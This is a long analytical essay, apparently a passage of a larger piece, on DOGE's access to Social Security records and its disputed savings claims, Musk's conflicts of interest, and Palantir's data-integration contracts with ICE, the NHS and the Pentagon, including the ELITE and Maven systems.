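The Social Security Administration holds the birth dates, addresses and often the bank details of practically everyone in the country. For people who apply for disability benefits, it also holds medical histories, including mental health treatment and HIV tests. DOGE staff wanted this information to look for fraud and waste. According to a former acting chief of staff, the agency had normally started reviewers on anonymised data and shown them named records only where something looked suspicious.

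Two unions and an advocacy organisation sued in February 2025 under the Privacy Act, which lets agency employees see personal records only when they need them for their work. Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland temporarily blocked DOGE's access on 20 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 17 April. She let DOGE staff use anonymised data once they had met the agency's usual training and background-check rules. They could also see particular people's records if they explained in writing why they needed them. She had asked the government several times why the team needed more than that, and found its answers "imprecise, contradictory, and insufficient". The full appeals court voted nine to six against suspending the injunction.

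The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 6 June, in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). In a short unsigned order, the majority listed the usual considerations, such as who was likely to win and who would be harmed in the meantime, and concluded without explaining why that they favoured the government. Justice Elena Kagan would have refused the request. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote a dissent, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined.

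Jackson mainly argued about urgency. A party seeking emergency relief must show that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and she thought the government had shown only that it didn't want to wait. Ordinary people couldn't get their privacy back once their records were disclosed. The government complained that judges were micromanaging the executive branch, and Jackson answered that this is simply what being bound by law involves. The government had a serious argument about the statute, because members of a DOGE team could count as agency employees and courts don't usually decide which files an employee needs. But that argument bears on who would eventually win, not on whether the government needed emergency relief, and Hollander's conditions would have let much of the work continue while the courts decided the case.

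On the same day, the Court halted a separate order that would have made DOGE hand internal records to a watchdog group. As the legal commentary site CAFE points out, both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether DOGE had acted lawfully. Together, they let DOGE read the public's files while delaying the release of its own records. The administration has maintained that the DOGE Service keeps its papers under the Presidential Records Act, which puts them out of reach of ordinary public requests for years. In April 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that this Act is unconstitutional. If that is right, it is unclear which law would require the service to keep the papers at all.

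The courts had also relied on an inaccurate account of what DOGE staff were doing. In January 2026 the Justice Department filed corrections to testimony that senior Social Security officials had given in the case. This was the administration's first admission that DOGE staff had mishandled the data, according to *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026), an article on Representative John Larson's website. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) gives the dates. On 3 March 2025 a DOGE team member sent the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file with the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and copied in Steve Davis. The Social Security Administration has been unable to open the file to check its exact contents. According to Larson's office, the agency also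 doesn't know whether Davis opened it. From 7 to 17 March, staff shared data through Cloudflare, a commercial internet company whose servers the agency had not approved for this. The agency can't tell what they shared or whether it is still on those servers.

One correction concerned two DOGE team members who had been in touch with an advocacy group that wanted to find voter fraud and "overturn election results in certain States", according to the filing quoted in Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Worker at SSA Signed Agreement With Group*. One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group. Emails suggested the group might have wanted Social Security data to match against voter rolls, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ admits DOGE may have mishandled Social Security data*. The Justice Department had found no evidence that the group received any, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The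 matter went to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their positions for political purposes. Common Dreams adds that DOGE staff may have opened records while a court order barred them from it.

The file, the sharing through Cloudflare and the contacts with the advocacy group all date from March 2025. The first two came before Hollander's first order, so no injunction could have prevented them. The agency learned of the voter agreement only in November, during an unrelated review, five months after the Supreme Court had ruled. The corrections make the risk Jackson described look much less hypothetical, though they don't show that she was right about the Privacy Act. The agency was supposed to be supervising this access and didn't know what was happening.

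Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, had made a more serious allegation in August 2025. He said DOGE staff had put a copy of the records of everyone with a Social Security number in a cloud system without proper oversight. The corrections support his general complaint that staff bypassed safeguards, but they describe different episodes and don't confirm his allegation about the copied records.

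### What DOGE said it saved

Before the election, Musk had spoken of cutting $2 trillion. He reduced the target to $1 trillion and then to about $150 billion. DOGE published its results on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, where its claimed savings eventually reached $215 billion. About $110 billion came from individual contracts, grants and leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the other $105 billion came under headings such as programme changes, regulatory savings and workforce reductions, and outsiders cannot check it item by item.

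GAO spent more than a year checking the itemised savings. For *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), its auditors matched the entries against government databases of contracts, grants and leases, then tried to reproduce the savings figures. They also studied 21 contracts at the Defense and Health departments in detail. DOGE never answered their questions. By the end of March 2025, it had removed the identifying details of USAID's contracts from the page, but GAO had downloaded a copy and could still match about half of them.

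| Category | Savings DOGE listed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | $27.4 billion came from contracts with no termination on record |
| Grants | $49.2 billion | GAO could not verify the method behind 96 percent |
| Leases | $113 million | The entries added up to $53.5 million, and to $31.8 million after corrections |
| Everything else | about $105 billion | Outside the review |

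DOGE's stated formula for contract savings subtracted the money already committed from a contract's maximum possible value, including optional extensions. Suppose a contract has a maximum value of $100 million, and the agency has committed $40 million and expects to need $60 million in all. Ending the contract avoids $20 million of spending, but the formula gives $60 million. The formula also leaves out settlement costs. GAO found that DOGE had used it for only 27.5 percent of its reported contract savings. For another 40 percent, GAO could not determine how DOGE had calculated the savings.

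GAO found no termination in the procurement database for the contracts that make up the $27.4 billion, but agencies may have saved money on them in other ways, such as by withdrawing funds or lowering a contract's ceiling. USAID also never entered several thousand terminations in the database, because it had lost the staff who would have done so. Excluding USAID, contracts with no termination on record still account for 39 percent of the contract savings, or about $24 billion.

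DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. After defence officials explained what the contract was for, DOGE agreed to leave it alone but kept the $1.7 billion on its savings page. It also claimed $4 billion from an Air Force network contract whose ceiling had fallen by $3.75 billion. An Air Force official told GAO that the ceiling could go back up if the work required it. In a third case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million of optional work from a contract, extended the contract for six months, and then gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without competition.

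DOGE claimed $7.5 billion in savings on the 21 contracts. GAO could identify $77.8 million in withdrawn funds, about 1 percent of that amount. It also found lowered contract ceilings, which may or may not prevent later spending. The sample is too small and selective to apply that percentage to all the savings DOGE posted. DOGE also missed some savings. It recorded none for an expiring COVID testing contract from which the Health Department withdrew about $50 million.

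The stated formula can't have worked as described for grants, because the federal spending database contains no total value for an individual grant. GAO tried three other formulas, and they reproduced the claimed savings for grants worth only 4 percent of the total.

The savings from cancelled leases were small, and the published totals differ. DOGE displayed $113 million for 264 leases, although its own entries added up to $53.5 million. Of the 264, 108 were already set to end before DOGE existed, and others were still active. GAO's corrected figure is $31.8 million, which does not account for moving costs or penalties. Some cancellations cost the government money. After one landlord refused to withdraw a termination notice, the government had to sign a new five-year lease that cost over $1.5 million more a year.

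A separate GAO review found a similar gap at the Department of Homeland Security. The department said that ending 438 contracts could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. GAO found that the department had freed a net $92 million. The larger figure includes possible spending years in the future.

### Musk's companies and their regulators

Federal law makes it a crime for an official, including a special government employee, to take part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that affects his own finances. A case against Musk would therefore need evidence that he took part in a decision that affected his companies. There is plenty of evidence that decisions affected his companies, but not much that he took part in them.

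The cuts reached several agencies with power over his businesses:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have supervised the payment service that Musk's social network, X, was planning. He posted "CFPB RIP" as DOGE staff arrived there in February 2025, and Vought, its acting director, soon halted most of its work.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software. It lost several people from its small office for automated vehicles, but it opened a new investigation of Tesla that October.
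- The Food and Drug Administration dismissed about 20 people from an office that reviews devices such as the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink. Within about a week it was asking some of them to return.
- The National Labor Relations Board had a case against SpaceX. Trump dismissed one of its members, which left it without enough members to rule on cases.

The post about the consumer bureau shows that Musk wanted it closed, but not that he ordered the closure. An official with his interests should still have stayed away from the subject. The dismissals at the Food and Drug Administration affected recent hires across the agency, so the Neuralink reviewers may have lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to Neuralink. Trump had his own reasons to weaken the labour board, and many Republicans had wanted to abolish the consumer bureau since its creation.

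A whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board said in April 2025 that a large amount of data had left its systems in early March, after DOGE engineers gained access. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) reports that the two DOGE staff assigned to the board did not access its IT systems from 16 April to 25 July 2025. That period begins after the events he described, so the finding neither supports nor refutes his allegation, which remains unresolved.

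To quantify Musk's conflict of interest, a Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff estimated in April 2025 that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in possible federal penalties when Trump took office. The figure is their potential liability, not the amount they escaped paying. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a list of government actions that it said had profited Musk. *Difficulties Documenting DOGE* (2026), an editorial in a journal for government-documents librarians, includes the list among several sources. Such a list can show that Musk benefited, but the government may have had other reasons for those actions.

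The White House said Musk would excuse himself if a conflict of interest came up. He filed his financial disclosure confidentially, so outsiders couldn't check for conflicts. In March and April 2025, the Office of Government Ethics asked the White House about possible problems involving Musk and other DOGE staff. The White House's ethics official replied that the White House had improved its processes, and the Office of Government Ethics closed the matter. After Musk left government, the Government Accountability Office sent one letter to him at Tesla's headquarters and another to a policy adviser at Tesla's Washington office, and got no reply to either.

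GAO's wider check of ethics records was also incomplete. Using court filings, public statements and agency responses, it identified 206 people who had held DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President by the end of January 2026. At least 27 were special government employees, but GAO couldn't determine whether the same was true of more than 150 others. Of the 25 agencies it asked for records, nine supplied them, covering 64 people; six said they had nobody who qualified; and ten didn't provide what it had requested in time. The White House supplied no individual records.

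Of the 64 people, 49 had completed ethics training, 18 had completed record-keeping training, and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Seven of those disclosures were late, and no official signed off on four. Many of the 64 were on loan from other agencies, which may hold the missing paperwork, so the gaps don't prove that people ignored the rules. But because of the gaps, Congress's auditor could not establish, even after more than a year, whether most DOGE staff had disclosed their finances.

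The Office of Government Ethics told the Government Accountability Office that it won't review the DOGE Service's ethics programme in the next four years, because the temporary organisation has closed. Trump dismissed the ethics office's director in February 2025, a few weeks after dismissing about 17 inspectors general. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), an advocacy group, counts 274 fewer full-time ethics officials across the executive branch, and 40 percent of ethics offices said they needed more resources.

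### The defence, and what changed

DOGE's defenders point out that Trump won the election after promising to put Musk in charge of a drive against waste. They add that a president may take advice from whomever he likes, and that his lawful appointees signed the cancellations. In their view, DOGE made the bureaucracy answer to the voters, which is the opposite of capture. They also argue that earlier reformers got very little by asking agencies to find their own savings, so only an outsider who moved quickly and broke things was likely to succeed. Musk took no salary, and Tesla's profits fell by 71 percent in the first quarter of 2025, partly because his politics put off buyers.

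Voters can choose a president who wants a smaller government, but they also elect Congress, which had approved the spending and created the agencies. The Clinton administration cut more than 400,000 federal jobs over about seven years, using buyouts that Congress authorised. Those cuts were slower than the Department of Government Efficiency's, but they produced a larger reduction with far less litigation.

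The waste is real too. Federal agencies made an estimated $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to The Center Square's *$186 billion in federal payment errors likely an undercount*. An improper payment can be fraud, an honest error or a payment with missing paperwork. The total rose by $24 billion from the year before, even though DOGE had sought personal data to find such payments. The rise is weak evidence about DOGE's effect either way, because the fiscal year began almost four months before DOGE did and the estimates change for many reasons.

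Total federal spending rose from about $6.8 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to about $7 trillion in 2025. Most of the growth came from pensions, health care and interest, which DOGE largely left alone. But the government also committed more money to contracts ($793 billion, up from $756 billion) and grants ($1,242 billion, up from $1,210 billion). Spending might have risen further without DOGE, but these totals rule out savings on the scale Musk had promised. Cancelling a grant doesn't by itself reduce spending, because the agency can often give the money to someone else unless it expires or Congress takes it back.

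The effect on staff was much larger. Kupor said that about 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, which would cut the workforce by roughly a tenth. Most left voluntarily, though many expected to be fired. If each job costs about $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting 250,000 jobs saves a little under $40 billion a year, or about half of one percent of federal spending. Lost tax revenue offsets some of that saving. The tax agency had lost around a quarter of its workforce by the middle of 2025, and tax auditors usually bring in more money than they cost.

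Agencies reversed some of the dismissals. The agency that looks after nuclear weapons fired several hundred people in February 2025 and tried to bring nearly all of them back within days. The Agriculture Department did the same with staff working on bird flu. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, asked hundreds of employees to return that autumn, after some had spent seven months on paid leave. Musk said in December 2025 that DOGE had been only somewhat successful, and that he wouldn't do it again.

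The harm from closing USAID is the hardest to measure and probably the largest. Cavalcanti and colleagues, writing in the *Lancet* in 2025, projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued, about 4.5 million of them among children under five. The projection extrapolates from the estimated correlation between USAID funding and death rates in 133 countries over two decades, and the actual number depends on how much of the work the State Department, other donors and the countries themselves take over. Rubio told Congress in May 2025 that nobody had died because of the cuts, but reporters have since described patients who died after losing food or medicine that the agency had paid for.

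A later president could not restore USAID with a new order alone. Its specialists have found other work, many of the local organisations it paid have closed, and the State Department told GAO that it couldn't access USAID's old systems to look up which contracts and grants had ended.

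## Palantir and the government's data

Palantir's software has run inside some federal agencies for more than a decade, whereas DOGE's teams spent months in them. The company sells software that links an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search them together and act on the results. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three partners founded it in 2003, with early money from the CIA's venture fund. In 2014 the Obama administration awarded it a $41 million contract for a case-management system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025). Since 2025 the government has bought much more from Palantir, often without competition.

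### From separate files to one screen

Most agencies keep a separate database for each job. One lists benefit claims, another vehicles, another border crossings, and the same person can appear in all of them with their name spelled slightly differently. Palantir's software connects to these databases and turns their rows into objects, such as people, places, vehicles and events, with links between them. A row in a vehicle register becomes a car, the name beside it becomes a person, and a link records that this person owns that car. An investigator who looks up the car can then move to the owner, the owner's addresses and any earlier case that mentions the car or the owner. Palantir calls this shared model of objects and links an "ontology".

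Palantir has two main government products, Gotham and Foundry. Gotham is mostly for investigators, analysts and soldiers. Foundry is more general, and customers can build their own applications on top of the joined data, according to TechRadar's *Palantir awarded $1 billion DHS contract for AI and data analytics rollout*. ICE's case system, Investigative Case Management, was built on Gotham. ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019), which explains why the agency was buying only from Palantir, lists six kinds of subject the system can link: people, vehicles, vessels, aircraft, businesses and "things". Administrators can control who sees which records, and the software logs who opened or changed them.

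If a man gives his address when he enrols in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, such a system can pass it far beyond that programme.

1. The health authorities store the address in his enrolment file.
2. A 2025 agreement allows ICE to receive personal data on nearly 80 million Medicaid patients.
3. ELITE, a tool that Palantir built for ICE, combines the address with other files. Its user guide names about a dozen sources, including criminal records, court judgments and immigration files, and some of the data concerns US citizens.
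4. The tool gives the address a "confidence score", an estimate of whether the man still lives there.
5. If ICE thinks he may be deportable, an officer sees him as a pin on a map and can open a dossier on him.

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* and *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* made the map, the dossier and the score public in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the use of Medicaid data, and La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026) describes the other data sources. A group of states sued over the Medicaid agreement, and in December 2025 a federal judge let ICE have basic details such as addresses but not health records.

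Information also flows the other way, from an officer's notes to other agencies. In January 2026 an ICE agent in Maine, whom court papers call J.C., photographed people who were watching immigration arrests and created records on eight of them in Investigative Case Management. The government says he thought they might threaten officers. In March border officers gave one of the eight, Carlyn Williams, extra screening when she returned from Canada with her spouse. In September the government acknowledged that J.C.'s entry had led to the stop. Williams learned this only because she and others had sued. ICE bought the software to share one officer's suspicions with others, and it did that here. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* traces the record through the court papers.

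### Why agencies rarely leave

In 2019 ICE asked other companies whether they could maintain its case system, under an order worth about $49.9 million. Four replied, and ICE rejected them all because maintaining the system meant changing Gotham's source code, which Palantir doesn't share. This reasoning is almost circular, since ICE needed Palantir mainly because it was already using Palantir's software. But ICE also compared the cost of buying another product or commissioning a new one, and reasonably argued that scrapping a system that had been fully working for only two years would be wasteful. It limited the order to 42 months and promised to keep looking for ways to open the work to competition. In January 2026 ICE announced the purchase of a modernised version, again from Palantir alone.

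Three things make switching hard.

The data model is probably the biggest obstacle to replacing Palantir. ICE owns its data, including the results of analysis, and Palantir must return what the government supplied at no extra cost. But an agency that gets its tables back still has to rebuild the links between them, the screens its officers use and the steps each case goes through. According to Biometric Update's *DHS faces widening vendor lock-in risks across biometric and identity systems*, it is unresolved whether ICE's ownership rights would be enough to let it rebuild these on a competitor's platform.

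ICE's agents and analysts know the current system, and in an April 2025 justification the agency named retraining as one cost of replacing it. Palantir also sends engineers to work alongside customers and adapt the software to them. This is a large part of why customers like the product, but it also means that Palantir employees hold some of the knowledge of how an agency's system works.

The last obstacle is security approval. ICE required its new case system to have FedRAMP High certification, the government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, on the first day of the contract. That is sensible for police records, but a rival has to spend heavily on certification before it knows whether it will win a contract. ICE would then need more time to approve the replacement for use on its own network.

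ICE's requirements narrowed the field further. It wanted one integrated platform for case management and data analysis, including a central store for all its investigators' law enforcement data, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir*. That ruled out combining two products from different companies. ICE says its market research covered 42 vendors, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it wrote the requirements around its needs or around Palantir's product.

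The best argument for buying from Palantir is ICE's experience of trying to do without it. ICE's investigations branch spent more than $150 million on its own analysis platform, RAVEn. In August 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, reported that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it, and ICE has begun to retire it. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, concludes that moving to a platform that already works is sound engineering. I agree that this is a good reason not to build another RAVEn, but it doesn't show that only Palantir could do the job.

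Agencies depend on other suppliers in the same way. DHS can't maintain its own fingerprint-matching software because the French company Thales has the source code, and none of the 14 companies that answered an inquiry could take over the work. Holding a competition doesn't always help. In August 2026, after complaints from industry, ICE dropped a plan to buy up to $125 million of data services from Thomson Reuters without competition. It then asked for bids and received only one, from Thomson Reuters, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*. Supplier dependence is an old problem in government computing, but it matters more with Palantir because of what agencies use its software for.

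### Immigration enforcement

In April 2025 ICE added a system called ImmigrationOS to an existing Palantir order. ICE's *Investigative Case Management* notice lists three functions: choosing whom to arrest, tracking in near real time who leaves the country voluntarily, and managing each case from identification to deportation. ICE asked for a prototype by late September, and on 25 September it awarded Palantir another $29.9 million. ICE's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) Immigration OS Continued Support* (2025) again names Palantir as the only possible source. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* reports that the federal contract record lists the same amount on the same date for ELITE, so ImmigrationOS and ELITE are probably parts of one project.

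ICE has used ELITE to choose places as well as people. In sworn testimony in an Oregon case, an ICE official compared it to Google Maps and said officers would go to a denser area rather than to a single pin with a 10 percent chance that the person lived there. Skinner (2026), a critic of Palantir, writes in the blog post *Repression as a service* that the tool's manual warns against using it for mass prioritisation of such places. If he quotes the manual correctly, ICE went against this warning, which doesn't bind customers.

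DHS describes the tool much more mildly. It says ELITE produces "normalized address data" and shouldn't be the principal basis for any decision with legal consequences. DHS therefore doesn't classify it as "high-impact" AI, which is subject to stricter rules. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, point out that this classification conflicts with the testimony, and that the public still doesn't know how accurate the tool is, how ICE trains officers to use it or what human review takes place. I find the department's position weak because, even if an address score is never the legal ground for an arrest, it helps officers decide which street to drive to, and that affects everyone on the street, including people with every right to be there.

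Federal law generally requires an agency to publish a privacy assessment when it adopts new technology that handles personal data. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported that the government never published one for ELITE. The department's website links to a document, but La Opinión notes that it dates from 2019, before ICE acquired the tool, and covers a different database.

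Public figures for Palantir's contracts need careful reading because an agreement's ceiling can be far larger than its obligations. The ceiling is the most an agency may order, and an obligation is money it has legally committed to an order. Payment comes later, as the company delivers. DHS signed a software agreement with the reseller Carahsoft in July 2026 with an estimated value of $2.7 billion, and had obligated about $97 million of it when Biometric Update checked the records for *DHS $2.7B software deal highlights barriers to competition, vendor lock-in*.

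ICE has obligated about $303 million to Palantir across three orders, though it may not have paid all of it. Two of the orders date from 2026, one of $86.3 million for the deportation branch's case system and one of $45.8 million for the investigators' system. The remaining $171 million or so is for an order that ICE first placed in 2022 and has kept enlarging. In February 2026, before ICE placed the two new orders, DHS signed a five-year agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion. Any agency in the department can now buy from Palantir under it without a separate competition.

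### Visas, farms and taxes

In October 2026 ICE disclosed that it had cancelled a competition for the system officers use to record their checks on visa applicants. The work was fairly small, at an estimated $5 million to $10 million over five years. ICE had asked companies for information in May and planned to invite bids in July, but its leadership decided to move the system onto Palantir's Foundry. Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* found no explanation for the choice, no schedule for the move and no cost.

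Palantir had no disclosed contract for the move. The only award was $1.65 million to the current contractor, Steampunk, to keep the old system running for up to two years. ICE was still looking for a firm to move the records, so companies may yet compete for that work, but ICE has given no sign that it will consider other platforms for storing them.

Visa data has flowed into a Palantir-based analysis system since at least 2014, but the officers' own working files will now be stored on the company's platform too. In 2022 the department's inspector general found problems in those files. In a sample of 120 applications, analysts hadn't adequately supported their conclusions in 13, and another two had incomplete notes because of faulty data transfers. The inspector general's three recommendations were still open in October 2026, and ICE has not said how it will check the records when it moves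 them.

The Agriculture Department's use of Palantir is easier to like. Under an agreement worth up to $300 million, the company is combining farmers' records so that a farmer doesn't need separate appointments with three officials who can't see each other's files. FedScoop's *Agriculture Department kicks off $300M Palantir deal on IT, national security work* quotes Palantir staff who say combining the records also improves security, because a record's detailed permissions tend to get lost when one agency exports it to another.

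Tax records are more sensitive, and the facts are less clear. *Wired* reported in April 2025 that DOGE staff and Palantir engineers were building a single point of access to the tax agency's databases. Common Dreams' *Trump Nominates Palantir Executive to Head Cybersecurity Agency* calls the result a "mega-database" of private taxpayer information. Palantir denies building any master database on Americans and says each agency's data stays separate. Both sides may be partly right. Several agencies can each run Foundry without sharing records, but using the same software makes their data much easier to join technically, and privacy then depends mostly on the law.

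That law is under strain. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove rules that stop them from sharing unclassified data. In November 2025, a federal judge found that the tax agency had probably broken the law by giving ICE the addresses of tens of thousands of taxpayers. The watchdog group American Oversight sued the tax agency, ICE and three other bodies in 2026 over their use of Palantir systems. Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee from January 2027, intends to question Palantir about its work with government data. An aide said "compulsory processes", which would include subpoenas, are possible if the company doesn't answer.

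### Britain's health service

NHS England has a £330 million contract with Palantir for a "federated data platform", which is supposed to help hospitals manage waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. According to Banner and Backbone, the Guardian reported in autumn 2026 that 29 of the hospital trusts NHS England listed as "realising benefits" said the platform wasn't live or that they weren't using its applications. NHS England replied that nearly 140 trusts had reported benefits, and that its list included trusts that use the tools only for back-office data work.

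These statements are compatible if a trust can count as benefiting even when its doctors and managers never open the platform. The list would then be a poor measure of whether the software is worth its price. But evidence from 29 trusts doesn't show that the software has failed elsewhere.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wants the government to use a break clause in 2027. The Financial Times reported that ministers will instead extend the contract because a review found that leaving would be too disruptive. It also reported that they plan to look for a British alternative that could replace Palantir in about two years. I think this is the more worrying of the two reports. Britain followed the standard advice for avoiding dependence on a supplier by negotiating an exit in advance, but then found leaving too disruptive, even though some of its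 hospitals say they don't use the platform.

### The Pentagon

Palantir won its place as a US Army supplier through a lawsuit. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the Army had broken the law by planning to build new intelligence software without properly considering whether a commercial product would do. An appeals court agreed in 2018, and Palantir later won much of the work. The company had a good case, and the Army's own system was unpopular with many soldiers. Agencies now often explain in writing why they need not consider Palantir's competitors, even though Palantir itself had sued to be considered.

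In August 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir, with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) gives the Army's reasons, including faster delivery and an end to reseller fees. A single large buyer can also bargain for a discount. The Army could stop ordering long before it reaches the ceiling. But a unit that needs data software can now get Palantir's with very little paperwork, while a competitor's product would need a new contract.

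Maven is the company's most important military system. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google left it in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, and helps officers find and choose targets. It had more than 20,000 active users by May 2025, and in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened accounts to staff at every level, according to The Vanguard USA. Senior officials told Arms Control Today that the military used Maven, which by then included Anthropic's Claude, to identify top-priority targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

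The Pentagon decided in 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own budget line. The armed services can then plan their training and other purchases around it for years, which makes it harder to drop. The change also helps oversight, because Congress can see, question and cut a budget line more easily than it can follow money scattered across dozens of agreements.

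On 4 August 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to find up to $244 million for Palantir's work through March 2027, and to look for more money for the period through the end of 2028, according to a draft memo obtained by Federal News Network. Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping to find delays in the production and maintenance of critical munitions, which are a problem after a war that used up many of those munitions. He didn't specify which programmes the money would support. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) adds that the memo orders agencies to find uses for the software and doesn't mention the written justifications that the law requires for sole-source contracts. Officials could still write them for each order. But Feinberg chose the company first, whereas an agency normally identifies a need, looks at who could meet it and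 then finds the money.

Karp tells critics of Palantir's military work that it deters war. He told investors in November 2026 that his products are "built to avoid war", because an enemy who expects terrible losses won't start one. The argument is old and respectable, but it doesn't justify skipping competition, since a rival's software could deter an enemy just as well.

Palmer Luckey started Anduril, which makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them, in 2017 with several former Palantir employees and backing from Thiel's venture fund. But Anduril is easier to replace than Palantir because it mostly sells equipment, which more companies can make. A government unhappy with one maker's drones can buy the next batch from another. When DHS offered up to $1.5 billion of counter-drone work in 2026, 47 companies bid, and Anduril was one of seven winners in the smaller of two categories,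 according to FedScoop's *DHS begins $1.5B spending spree on drone defense*.

The difference may not last. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril its own merged agreement, worth up to $20 billion, and the company wants its Lattice software to connect other manufacturers' equipment too. If Lattice becomes the standard, Anduril will have a position like Palantir's at ICE.

### How much the government pays

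The main US figures measure different things.

| Agreement or order | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Army, August 2025 | up to $10 billion over ten years | Ceiling |
| Homeland Security, February 2026 | up to $1 billion over five years | Ceiling |
| Agriculture, 2026 | up to $300 million | Ceiling |
| Pentagon memo, August 2026 | up to $244 million | Instruction to find money |
| Three ICE orders | about $303 million | Obligations |
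| All US government work, July to September 2026 | $953 million | Palantir's revenue |

Adding the rows together would count some amounts twice, because some of ICE's orders fall under the Homeland Security ceiling and part of the revenue comes from these same agreements. Revenue is the best guide to how much work the government is actually buying. It is the amount the company counts as earned in the period, though the cash may arrive earlier or later.

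Palantir (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue from the US government almost doubled in a year, from $486 million to $953 million. Revenue from US companies grew faster, to $984 million, and exceeded government revenue for the first time. The US government accounted for about 41 percent of total revenue of $2.313 billion.

This changes the balance between Palantir and its government customers. The total ICE has obligated on the three orders over four years equals about 13 percent of Palantir's current quarterly revenue. Palantir could probably drop ICE tomorrow with little direct financial harm, although other agencies might retaliate. ICE couldn't leave Palantir that quickly. The small sum also makes money alone a poor explanation of why Palantir does the work, which Karp has often said he believes in.

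### Do permissions and logs restrain officials?

Karp argues that his software protects the public from the state. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, he wrote that the best defence of privacy is a platform with detailed permissions, so that officials see "only what ought to be seen", and logs for catching people who misuse it. The same month, he said on television that critics of ICE should be out protesting for "more Palantir".

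This argument has some merit. The Social Security Administration still can't say what DOGE staff sent through an outside company's servers in March 2025. If the staff had worked in a system that logged every export, the agency might at least have known what they sent. Paper files and emailed spreadsheets have no such record, and plenty of officials have misused both.

The customer decides what its users should be able to see. Palantir says that "customers own and control their data", which is reassuring for people who fear that the company is reading the files but doesn't help those who fear ICE. An agency's own administrators set the permissions, so these can stop an officer who breaks the agency's policy but can't stop the agency when the policy is the problem.

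The two ICE cases bear this out. According to Loftus, new recruits got access to ELITE before they had passed their background checks, while the agency was rushing to hire more than 12,000 people. ICE could have used permissions to keep them out but didn't. In Maine, J.C. was able to create records on people who had been watching arrests. The system evidently kept enough information to trace the border stop back to him, which counts in Karp's favour. But a log is useful only if someone who is allowed to read it is willing to act on it, and here it took a lawsuit to make the government disclose the link.

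An independent audit could settle some of this by sampling searches, checking whether each officer had a legitimate reason, and finding out what happened to those who didn't. No such audit of ICE's Palantir systems appears to be public. In February 2026 the DHS inspector general began an audit of how the department manages, shares and secures data, according to FedScoop's *ICE investments in data analysis tools continue with renewed Whooster deal*. That audit may cover some of these questions.

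The nearest thing to a published test is a September 2025 memo in which the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version of a new battlefield command system as very high risk, because the Army couldn't control who saw what or check what users were doing. Anduril led the project, and Palantir was one of its partners. Palantir said nobody had found a vulnerability in its own platform, and the Army said the contractors quickly dealt with the problems. The memo is weak evidence about Palantir's established products because the system was a prototype built by several companies, but it does suggest that buying from these firms doesn't guarantee working permissions and logs. The Army found the gaps because it had an official whose job was to look for them and who could refuse approval.

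Other checks on the company are weaker. Thirteen former employees published a letter in May 2025 accusing Palantir of helping to normalise authoritarianism, but it had no visible effect on the company's contracts. Storebrand, a Norwegian investor, sold a stake of about $24 million in 2024 over Palantir's work in Israel. According to Cohen, the founders hold just under half of the votes, so other shareholders can do little except sell.

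### Shares, jobs and the CISA nomination

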